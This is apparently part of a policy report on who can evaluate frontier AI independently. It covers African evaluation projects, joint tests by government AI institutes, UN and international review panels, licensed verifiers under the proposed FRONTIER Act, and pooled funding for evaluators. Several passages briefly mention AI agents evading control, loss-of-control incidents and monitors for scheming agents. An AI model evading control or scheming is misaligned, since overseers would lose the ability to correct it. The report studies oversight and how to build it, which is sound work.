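The researchers applied the framework to twelve African projects from 2022 to 2025. In four of them, outsiders controlled the infrastructure and most or all of the design. In one, hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for a study of an AI model that reads fetal ultrasounds, and a team in Spain did all the analysis. The model was trained on a single ordinary graphics card, so a lack of expensive computers did not keep the hospitals out.

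In five more projects, Africans led the design but controlled no infrastructure. Two were reviews that ran no models. The other three came from Masakhane, an African research community, and depended on companies' credits or short-term grants. One of the three tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using free credits from OpenAI, and several of its co-authors worked for OpenAI.

In the remaining three, African teams controlled the design and at least part of the infrastructure. Only Sunbird AI's speech-recognition study in Uganda and a South African study of sentiment in tweets reached what the researchers call high independence. Both teams controlled the design and the infrastructure. Teams that designed a test without controlling the infrastructure reached partial independence at most.

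That result is partly true by definition, as the researchers acknowledge, because they define independence to include being able to run and repeat tests. It also depends on how they classify funding. They count a foundation's grant as a resource the evaluator controls, but not a company's credits, which the company can withdraw. A Hewlett Foundation grant paid for Sunbird's computing. Grants also end, and donors influence which questions analysts ask, so a stricter rule would have made Sunbird look less independent.

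The two successes needed few resources. Sunbird used about 20 hours on high-end chips, and the South African team had no specific funding and relied on volunteers. But both teams worked with models they had trained or adapted themselves, so their results are good evidence that an African institution can check local speech and language tools by its own standards, and much weaker evidence that it could check an unreleased model from OpenAI.

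### Kenya and the joint tests

The researchers also checked whether the same division appears among richer countries by looking at an international network of ten government institutes. The network has published three joint testing exercises: a pilot in November 2024, tests of languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and tests of AI agents in July 2025. The published account of the pilot names only the institutes that led it, those of Singapore, the UK and the US. The table shows each institute's main documented role in the other two exercises.

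| Institute | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| Japan | Helped lead and ran models | Translated and analysed |
| Australia | Ran models | Ran models |
| France | Supplied a cybersecurity test | Built new tasks and ran models |
| South Korea | Translated and analysed | Ran models |
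| EU AI Office | Gave comments | Ran models |
| Canada | Translated and analysed | Translated and analysed |
| Kenya | Analysed answers | Built new tasks and analysed answers |
| United States | Gave comments | Took no part |

In February 2025 Kenya's staff checked models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In July they took on considerably more, building ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with tools for the agents to use, so the exercise included risks familiar in Kenya. Singapore then ran the tasks on its own platform, supplied the guides for judging the results and led the analysis. There is no record that Kenya ran a model or had the right to repeat the tests later.

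Both exercises used AI models to score other models' behaviour. In July these automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers 15% to 41% of the time, depending on which model did the scoring. In most risk categories, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's reviewers could spot the mistakes in Kiswahili but didn't control the scoring.

Japan helped lead the February exercise and ran its own tests, yet the automated scorer still did worst in Japanese, disagreeing with people 18.9% of the time. This is evidence against the idea that Kenya's lack of control caused the poor scoring. National wealth doesn't fully explain which countries ran models, since there is no record of Canada running one. Singapore led all three exercises even though none of the leading frontier developers is based there, so a country can run serious tests without building frontier models.

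All of this comes from published documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. The documents don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models and couldn't, or agreed to specialise in other work. The twelve African projects were the ones with enough public documentation to study, so they may not be typical. Two of the joint exercises are also among the twelve, so the comparison with richer countries is not independent confirmation.

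The pilot tested Llama 3.1 405B, and Singapore's language tests in February used Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. Anyone can download these models. Testing them together was useful practice, but it avoided the hardest problem, which is getting several governments access to a company's unreleased model.

### Two shared reviews of the evidence

Countries can also review the evidence together, which is much cheaper than testing. Two international bodies do this, and Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian deep-learning pioneer, has a leading role in both.

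The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report after hosting the first AI safety summit in 2023. It picked Bengio as chair and provided the secretariat, so one country has borne much of the cost. The report reviews published research and includes no tests of its own. The second edition came out on February 3, 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU and the UN, nominated members of its advisory panel, according to PR Newswire (2026).

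The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) established the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The resolution gives the panel 40 members, with no more than two from any country or employer. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the secretary-general recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They serve three-year terms in a personal capacity.

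The panel gets staff support from existing UN budgets and relies on voluntary contributions for the rest. In its preliminary report, the panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and says it could not have done its work without them. The resolution also invites private companies to give, so an AI developer could become a donor. Donations must be public. Members must disclose their conflicts of interest, but the resolution doesn't require the UN to publish those disclosures.

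Like the International AI Safety Report, the UN panel only reviews existing research, and its mandate excludes military AI. It has worked quickly. It first met in March 2026, published its preliminary report in July, and released a brief on the attack on Hugging Face in September. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief concluded that stopping the attack did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable agents. By late November the panel had also produced a paper on the value of testing models in local languages. Its next annual report is due at a UN meeting in New York in 2027.

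The UN panel aims to be for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is for climate, according to AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026). Both panels review research without conducting their own, and both depend on voluntary contributions. But governments approve the IPCC's main summaries line by line, which is slow and lets them soften the wording, though it also makes the findings harder for them to disown. The UN's AI panel publishes without this approval, so it can respond to an incident within weeks, but governments remain free to ignore what it writes.

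The United States began to distance itself from the panel almost at once. Its representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (Euronews, 2026). She also called the selection process "nontransparent" and said the US would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, according to Inquirer. McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that the panel treats political choices as scientific ones. McNeil writes that the panel warns that a few companies hold too much power, while promoting a rapid spread of AI that would rely on those companies' investment. Neither critic identifies a false finding, but the General Assembly can decide in its 2027–28 session whether the panel continues, so the panel's members have to keep the support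 of enough governments.

Both reviews mostly depend on what AI developers and their chosen evaluators have published, and the UN panel has no right to demand a company's records. If nobody has tested a model in Amharic, even 40 experts can only report that the evidence is missing. The IPCC is less dependent on companies because climate scientists can measure the air without an oil company's permission.

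### What a joint testing body would need

A joint body that ran its own tests could fill some of these gaps. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* proposes conditions that anyone could check against the public record. Each member would lead the work on at least one type of harm, including how to score it. Members would get computing power and access to models directly, under written multi-year terms. The body would check its automated scorers separately in every language. Members could publish on their own and keep the tests they helped build. In the July 2025 exercise, Kenya partly met some of these conditions but fully met none.

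Sharing the staff would not be very expensive. At $300,000 per analyst, the figure assumed earlier for government institutes, a team of 50 would cost $15 million a year excluding computing, or $750,000 per country if 20 countries split it equally. The body could publish its findings for everyone but let only members choose what it tests, so that a country like Kenya would have a reason to join even though it could read the reports for free.

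Participants at a summit in Barbados in November 2026 proposed that countries share regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants countries to be able to test AI in their local contexts, and that he pointed to a UN-supported network of 27 centres in five regions. Guterres has also proposed a fund to build countries' AI capacity, with initial pledges of about $3 billion. The summit's declaration named no donors, and testing would have to compete with other projects the fund might support.

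Chips and money would still not give anyone access to an unreleased model. Countries could demand testing rights as a condition of buying AI systems. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, has argued for a similar condition that would let her government shut off a system it has bought. A developer could easily refuse Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, but would find it harder to refuse 20 or 30 countries buying on common terms. The EU already has the legal power to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and could in principle appoint the joint body's staff.

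### Will states share what they find?

Governments accept in general terms that they need each other. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands published in November, states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. But governments may still have reasons to withhold specific findings. For example, suppose British testers discover that an unreleased model can break into a type of controller used in power stations. The method may leak if they describe it to 20 governments, and Britain may not want to tell anyone if its own spies could use the flaw.

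Blomquist and colleagues suggest using trusted intermediaries and selective disclosure. In the British case, an intermediary could tell every member which controllers to fix, how urgent the problem is and how confident the testers are, while keeping the method secret. The other governments would have to trust what the intermediary told them. They could check more for themselves with the technique that AVERI and Google used on Gemini, which brings encrypted questions and the model together inside a protected enclave. Kenya could then ask a model its own questions without revealing them to the host country or the developer, though the developer would still have to agree.

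None of this helps when a government prefers to say nothing, so a joint body would probably do best with work of little military value. Blomquist and colleagues count test procedures, monitoring tools and incident response plans among the things countries can share without spreading dangerous capabilities. The joint exercises partly support this view, since France contributed its internal cybersecurity test in February 2025. However, governments can share a test more easily than its results on a secret model.

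The United States took no part in the July 2025 exercise, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that the US or China had made commitments at the Barbados summit. A joint body could start without them by testing models that anyone can download, including Chinese ones such as GLM-5.2. Its members would still depend on what the developers or the US government were willing to show them of unreleased American models.

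## Should developers hire verifiers licensed by the state?

A government that can't hire enough analysts could license private organisations, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), and have developers use them. Several American states and members of Congress took up the idea in 2026. Most of their plans would let a developer choose and pay its own verifier.

### How licensed verification works

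In its usual form, the model has five steps.

1. The government sets an outcome, such as an acceptably low risk of mass casualties, without prescribing how to measure or achieve it.
2. Private organisations apply for licences, and each explains how it would judge whether a developer meets the standard.
3. A developer picks one of the licensed organisations and pays it.
4. The IVO examines the developer and reports what it finds.
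5. If the IVO's work turns out to be poor, the government takes away its licence.

Under ordinary regulation, officials might require every developer to run a fixed set of tests. Two independent verification organizations (IVOs) could instead test for the same danger in different ways, and either could adopt a better method without waiting for a new law.

In 2019, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed that governments require AI developers to buy oversight from licensed private regulators and hold those regulators to public safety goals. They called this "regulatory markets". The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a version called "private governance" and likens it to bank supervision. Fathom, the nonprofit Andrew Freedman heads, turned Ball's version into model legislation, according to Weil.

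Supporters argue that legislators understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that any detailed rule legislators write may be out of date within months. Verifiers, they say, work closer to the technology, and competition gives them a reason to keep improving their methods. Freedman wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes", as Fathom (2026) put it when welcoming a federal bill based on this approach.

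Competition will make verifiers better at whatever developers pay them for. A developer that fears an accident will value a verifier who can find hidden faults, while one that mainly wants permission to carry on will value speed, a low price and a clean report. Most developers probably want some of each, so the case for IVOs depends on whether the rules give developers enough reason to pay for thoroughness.

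### What Congress and the states have proposed

The most detailed plan is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July. The table compares it with three state measures.

| | FRONTIER Act | California's SB 813 | Connecticut's pilot | Illinois' SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In committee | Failed | Law | Law |
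| Who licenses verifiers | A new Under Secretary of Commerce | The state attorney general | The consumer protection department, up to five | No licensing scheme |
| Who chooses the verifier | The developer | Typically the developer | Typically the developer | The developer |
| Who pays | The developer, by implication | Typically the developer | Typically the developer | The developer |
| What the verifier provides | A report to the regulator and the developer at least every six months | Certification against its own standards | Certification that a company can use in court | A yearly compliance audit |
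| What the developer gains | Relief from state rules on the same subjects | A shield from lawsuits over harm | Some help in lawsuits | It meets a legal duty |

Virginia has no scheme yet, but it has directed a state commission to study the model. Connecticut has gone furthest. Its governor signed a broad AI law containing the pilot in 2026, after a technology trade group asked for a veto, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

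Illinois' compliance audit checks whether a developer follows its own safety policy, while an IVO would assess whether the developer's safeguards are good enough. A company could pass the compliance audit by following a weak policy.

The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly compliance audit for developers that had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. Only "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need an IVO. An earlier draft, in June, applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and had CAISI license the verifiers, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

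In return, the bill would stop states from imposing their own new requirements on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The sponsors' summary lists the laws they had in mind, including Illinois' SB 315 (Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026)). Connecticut's pilot might survive, because it seems to offer companies an advantage without requiring anything of them.

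The bill would also give developers more protection from sudden orders like the one that made Anthropic cut off foreign users in June, a benefit that has received less attention. It sets out a procedure for suspending a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and it bars every federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on that ground in any other way.

### What an IVO would do under the FRONTIER Act

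The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon in ways that aren't publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. An IVO would therefore not examine unfair hiring decisions or users' dependence on chatbots. Its work would cover models that a developer uses only inside the company, where the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic began.

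To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods. The developer would then have to give the verifier access to the staff, systems and unredacted records it needs. The developer could impose security rules, but the verifier would have to describe any serious limit on its access in its report.

The IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold it. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it was doing about any recommended corrections, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether that was enough. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer would have to send the regulator a summary with the IVO's opinion and publish a redacted copy of the report.

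An IVO that learned something new and no longer stood by a favourable report would have seven days to correct it. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model.

The bill gives the government few options between a written recommendation and a suspension. A developer that failed to answer an IVO's report could be fined up to $1 million a day, but the bill leaves the rules on when a correction becomes compulsory to later regulations. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to have more power to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

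The system could also be slow to start. Developers would not need an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, so the first compulsory assessment could come 18 months after the bill became law, or later. If nobody qualified for a licence, the duty would never begin. Who qualified would depend largely on how the regulator defined independence from the industry. A loose definition would let in almost anyone, while a strict one could rule out Accenture because of its other business with Anthropic, and perhaps METR because it accepts free computing from developers.

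### Would developers pick the most lenient verifier?

A developer that chooses its own verifier can avoid the strict ones, much as banks shopped among credit rating agencies before 2008. Weil argues that competition, which is supposed to make the IVO model work, would instead push verifiers to be more lenient. This could happen even if every verifier were honest.

The FRONTIER Act's standard leaves verifiers plenty of room to disagree in good faith. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. If a model had expected benefits of $100 billion and could cause a $5 trillion catastrophe, a verifier who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% would count the risk as $50 billion and pass the model. One who put it at 3% would count $150 billion and fail it. No existing test can tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance. The Center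 for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is hard to build evaluations that reliably measure even what their designers intend.

The usual reply is that a lenient IVO would lose its licence, which raises L in the inequality p × L > F. The FRONTIER Act would require the regulator to revoke an IVO's licence if the models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard. The IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

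This exception is well designed because an IVO would protect itself by recording each fault it found in a report that the government receives at the same time as the client. A paid examiner would normally be tempted to keep quiet about a doubtful case, but here silence would be riskier than reporting it. The exception would probably also lead to a long list of cautious recommendations in every report, which could make the serious ones harder to spot.

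Verifiers can be held accountable for outcomes only if there are outcomes to observe, and catastrophes are rare. If an IVO has five clients, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, one will occur about every 20 years. If stricter verification halved the risk, one would occur about every 40 years. Nobody could tell a lenient verifier from a strict one by counting such rare events, and the first might already be the disaster that licensing was meant to prevent.

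Smaller failures would give the regulator more evidence for judging IVOs. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including the theft of a model's weights and any loss of control over a model. If an IVO's clients kept losing control of their agents, the regulator would have reason to doubt the IVO long before anyone died. But the number of reports would also depend on how closely each developer monitored its own systems, so an IVO with careless clients might appear to have a better record.

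The regulator would therefore have to judge the quality of an IVO's work directly. Weil replies that this would take enough expertise to second-guess the verifiers' technical judgements and enough independence to withstand pressure from powerful companies. If the government could build a regulator like that, it would have much less reason to outsource verification.

Gujarat's experience supports Weil. The state's pollution regulator could decertify auditors, but their reports were still unreliable. The power to revoke licences does little if the regulator can't tell which auditors deserve to lose them.

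Weil's argument is weaker on the number of analysts a regulator needs. They must be as good as the verifiers' own, but there can be fewer of them. Twenty could redo a tenth of the work of 200. Stein and colleagues counted fewer than 30 public staff behind the American system in which private firms audit company accounts, though accounts are easier to check than AI models and bad audits seldom cause deaths. A government that couldn't examine every frontier model might still be able to check a sample of the verifiers' examinations, though CAISI's budget wouldn't cover many of these checks.

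The FRONTIER Act includes several ways to make up for the regulator's lack of expertise:

- **Advance approval.** The Under Secretary would judge an IVO's methods before licensing it, and could revoke the licence if new technology made them obsolete.
- **Expert panels.** Outside specialists in particular risks could advise on whom to license and whose licence to revoke.
- **Repeat assessments.** The Under Secretary could order a new assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an earlier one.
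- **A yearly review of the market.** The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report on how many IVOs there were and how independent they were.

Repeat assessments look the most useful, because the regulator could use a competing IVO, which would have the skills to find mistakes and a commercial reason to look for them. But the bill doesn't require a different IVO to do the second assessment. In a market with only three or four firms, each might also be lenient with its rivals, knowing that they might soon be checking its own work.

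A small market also makes it harder to revoke a license. If Connecticut licensed its maximum of five IVOs, revoking one license would remove a fifth of them, and that IVO's clients would have to find another verifier that understood their systems. A regulator might tolerate mediocre work to avoid the disruption.

The government could also misuse revocation. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and the bill gives the post no protection from dismissal. After what happened to CAISI's directors in 2026, an IVO might reasonably worry about offending the White House as well as its client.

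The bill does least about the source of the pressure on IVOs, since it doesn't stop a developer from replacing one after a harsh report or limit how many years the two can work together. Its financial rules are stricter for compliance auditors, whose job is simpler. An auditor's fee can't depend on the results, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. IVOs' judgements are more subjective and matter more, but the bill only requires the Under Secretary to write conflict-of-interest rules for them, without specifying what those rules must prohibit. The regulator could apply the auditors' rules to IVOs and limit developers' ability to replace them.

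Letting the regulator assign each developer an IVO from the licensed list would do more. The developer could still pay the bill, but it could no longer choose an IVO for its optimism or drop one for being critical. Supporters would lose some of the competition they value because IVOs would no longer compete for clients, but IVOs could still compete for assignments if the regulator gave more work to those whose findings held up when others repeated the work. Licensing would then be worth having because it gives the government a list of qualified examiners and a legal right to their reports. It is much less useful if developers can choose their own examiners from that list.

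### Why a liability shield changes incentives

California's SB 813 would have made participation voluntary, so it offered developers an incentive to take part. A developer that met the standards of an accredited private organisation would have been protected from tort lawsuits by people it had harmed.

Without a shield, a developer has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than it saves in expected damages. Say a model has a 10% chance of doing $100 million of harm, and a $2 million monitoring system would halve that chance. The system would cut the developer's expected damages from $10 million to $5 million, so it is worth buying.

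With a full shield, the developer pays no damages whether or not it buys the monitoring system, so buying it saves the developer nothing unless the verifier's standards require it. But the developer would spend $3 million on a required measure that prevented only $1 million of harm, because the certificate is worth $10 million to it. Weil argues that a shield replaces a broad incentive to reduce risk with a narrow one to do whatever earns the shield.

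That would matter less if the standards listed every worthwhile precaution, but IVO supporters themselves argue that nobody can write such a list for a technology that changes so quickly. Verifiers can update their standards faster than a legislature can, but a developer will often know about a weakness in its own model before any verifier does. A shield removes the developer's financial reason to act on that knowledge.

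Protection from lawsuits also gives developers more reason to shop for a lenient verifier. If a certificate would save a developer $10 million in lawsuits, it is worth paying a lot for, and the verifier most willing to grant it can charge the most.

In Connecticut, certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it. Suppose victims won 60% of the cases they would have won had the developer not been certified. The monitoring system would then save the developer 60% of $5 million, or $3 million, and would still be worth its $2 million cost. If victims won fewer than 40% of those cases, it would cost more than it saved. Weaker legal protection preserves more of the incentive to be careful, but how much more depends on how judges and juries treat the certificate. It also gives developers less reason to volunteer, so few may apply.

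The bill in the House of Representatives avoids this trade-off for developers by making verification compulsory. Victims could still sue developers under ordinary state law, but the bill protects the verifiers. Victims could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed only if its wilful misconduct had caused a death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. A bank that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO, even if the IVO had deliberately lied about the model. The bill forbids such lies but sets no fine for them, so the main penalty would be losing the licence.

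A practical reason for this immunity is that a nonprofit of METR's size could not pay a billion-dollar judgment, and few organisations would apply for a licence if one mistake could bankrupt them. But immunity also lowers L in the inequality, when F is already high because the developer chooses the verifier. Capping damages at several times the verifier's yearly fee would leave the verifier with something to lose without deterring every applicant.

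### Prospects in the next Congress

The September accord at the White House left outside checks voluntary, and President Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). AVERI, the auditing institute that tested Gemini, wants the law to require audits of every frontier developer.

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it. Democrats won majorities in the House and Senate in November, and Trahan is rewriting the bill, possibly without Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would add disclosure and audit rules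 for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Trump could veto any version the new Congress passes.

Other drafts are competing with it. Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is writing a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Anthropic has privately sent members of Congress its own draft, which would require outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department to review each large developer regularly and report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours (Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026)). Under this draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. Like the original FRONTIER Act, the draft would override some state laws on outside evaluation.

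Trahan's new outline, released on November 19, would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, although the full text has not appeared. So if Congress let developers pick their own IVOs, a state could still try to require that a regulator assign them, by arguing that its rule was more protective.

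## Could developers pay into a common fund that others control?

A developer can pay for its own evaluation without choosing the evaluator. Several developers could pay into a common fund run by a body that none of them controls and that would hire the evaluators. Anthropic says it wants pooled funding in the long term, and the auditors in the Gujarat experiment got their fees from a central pool.

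### How a fund separates payer and examiner

A common fund needs several safeguards to keep a developer from influencing an evaluator's income. If contributions follow a fixed formula, a developer can't pay less after a bad report. An administrator from outside the industry holds the money. Published rules on which evaluators qualify make it harder to drop a critic quietly. The fund assigns an evaluator to each developer, pays the evaluator, and moves it to another developer after a set period.

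The effect shows up in the earlier example, where an evaluator stood to lose $5 million in fees by reporting a serious fault but only $2 million, on average, by lying. If a fund paid the fees, the developer couldn't end the contract. It could still complain, and the fund might drop the evaluator to keep the peace. If q is the chance of that happening, honesty pays when

q × $5 million < $2 million

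so q has to be below 40%. When the developer pays directly, q is close to 100%. A fund can therefore be a big improvement without being perfectly independent, but one that gave in to half of all complaints would still leave the evaluator better off lying.

A developer could pay its share into the fund and then refuse access to the evaluator it was assigned, so members would have to agree in advance to admit any evaluator the fund sent. Koivula and Tlaie, who have proposed a fund of this kind, also want a protected channel for evaluators to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

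They take their inspiration from steam boiler inspection in Germany. In 1865 a boiler exploded at a brewery, killing one person and injuring several. A qualified technician could have spotted the fault, but regular inspections were not yet common. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of the TÜVs, inspection bodies that now certify products from cars to medical devices.

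The boiler owners had good reasons to want strict inspectors. An explosion could wreck the owner's factory, and the association that inspected the boiler also insured it, so it could lose money by missing a fault. AI developers would probably bear a much smaller share of the damage if one of their models helped someone attack a hospital, so they have less reason to set up a strict fund on their own.

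### A fund that grows with spending on AI

In July 2025 Koivula and Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund, to which each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Capital spending is money for lasting assets such as data centres and chips. They put the top companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion, which gives contributions of

0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million

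0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

The proposal compares these sums to what large American companies pay for financial audits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founding members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, would bring the first contributors together and provide the first money. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and philanthropists could add to it.

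Capital spending has since grown enormously. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the companies' October 2026 forecasts for the full year, and the table applies the same rate to them.

| Company | Capital spending, 2026 | Contribution at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $110 million |
| Google | $195–205 billion | $97.5–102.5 million |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $85 million |
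| Meta | $135–145 billion | $67.5–72.5 million |
| Total | $720–740 billion | $360–370 million |

These estimates are too high, because the forecasts cover all capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses. But if only half of it counted as spending on general-purpose AI, the four companies would still contribute at least $180 million a year, more than twice METR's $71 million in new commitments.

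A fund this large would have trouble finding people to hire. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time employees focused on frontier AI. At the $300,000 per analyst assumed earlier, $360 million would pay for 1,200. The fund's income would also have jumped from $205 million in 2025, which is 0.05% of the $410 billion the same four companies spent that year, according to Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost*. Much of the increase would have to go to training and computing time at first, or it would mostly push up the salaries of the few experts available.

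Capital spending is also an awkward measure of what a developer owes. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so if Amazon built a data centre for Anthropic to use, Amazon would owe the contribution. The formula could also count rent, so that a developer renting $20 billion of computing power would owe $10 million. Contributions could also change for reasons unrelated to risk. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, which would have reduced its contribution by $2.5 million.

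### What developers have given voluntarily

The industry already has a common fund, the AI Safety Fund, though it serves a different purpose. It began in October 2023 and has raised more than $10 million (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund*). The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the McGovern and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor. At Koivula and Tlaie's rate, Microsoft alone could owe about eight times the amount raised so far for 2026.

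In December 2025 the Forum announced more than $5 million for 11 grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals. Apollo Research received money to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, and SecureBio received money to test whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI. The full list is in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

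This research is useful, and everyone benefits if the grantees publish their methods. But none of the 11 project titles describes an examination of a particular developer, and the grants don't replace the fees developers pay their evaluators. The fund is also too slow for testing new models. The Forum asked for these proposals in late 2024, about a year before the announcement, but an evaluator may have only days to examine a model before its release.

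The fund has also lost its outside administrator. The Meridian Institute ran it at first, an arrangement Koivula and Tlaie cite as a precedent for their proposal. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum, the developers' own association, now manages the remaining money. Nobody has shown that the Forum has favoured its members, but a fund meant to be independent shouldn't lose its independence because one nonprofit closes. Its rules could specify a replacement in advance, or an outside body to choose one.

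### Compulsory fees in Europe and New York

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines, such as TikTok and Google Search, to pay for the European Commission's supervision of them. The Commission estimates the next year's costs, divides them equally among the services, and adjusts each share for the service's number of users in the EU.

Suppose supervision costs €60 million and three services have 300 million, 200 million and 100 million users. Each starts with a €20 million share, and the adjustment changes these to €30 million, €20 million and €10 million. The method, set out in European Commission (2023), also caps each company's payment at 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous year. If the owner of the smallest service had a net income of €4 billion that year, it would owe only €2 million, and if it made a loss it would owe nothing.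 The regulator would then have to collect more from the others or accept a shortfall.

The EU bases its charges on what supervision will cost, and the 0.05% only caps what companies pay. Koivula and Tlaie's rate instead sets how much money the fund gets, regardless of how much it needs.

The fees charged in 2025 came to €54.8 million, and every company paid on time, including those challenging the fee in court, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The Commission had expected to spend €58.2 million on supervision that year but spent only €42.6 million, partly because it hired staff later than planned. It will take the surplus into account when it estimates its costs for 2027.

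Meta and TikTok sued over their first fees, for 2023. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions setting those fees, because the Commission had put its method of counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. The court found no error in the companies' duty to pay, and it kept the decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments become final so the Commission could correct them (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025)). By March 2026 both judgments were under appeal, and the Commission listed 11 pending cases, including cases brought by Google, Amazon and Zalando.

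The judges did not decide whether the Commission could fairly rely on outside companies' data to count users (Tar and Newman, 2025, *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*). Meta and TikTok also argued that the fee burdens profitable companies while exempting loss-making rivals with many users, according to Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle*. That complaint would be stronger in AI, where a company can build one of the world's most capable models and still lose money. A levy based on revenue or computing would avoid this problem, and legislators could prevent some of the lawsuits by defining that basis in the law.

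New York has already passed a levy on frontier developers. From January 1, 2027, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) requires those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year to share the costs of a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Those that don't pay may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The law requires "pro rata shares" but doesn't specify whether they are based on revenue, users or something else, which could lead to the same kind of dispute as in Europe.

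The New York office will receive incident reports and summaries of developers' own risk assessments. The law doesn't require it to hire outside evaluators, so the levy pays for people to read the developers' analysis but not necessarily to repeat it. The law may also face a federal challenge, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), because President Trump has ordered agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

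### What drug companies got for their fees

American drug regulation offers a much longer record. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether they may sell new medicines. In the 2025 fiscal year the agency spent $1.36 billion from fees and $399 million from taxpayers on reviewing drugs, so fees covered about 77% of the total, based on the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*.

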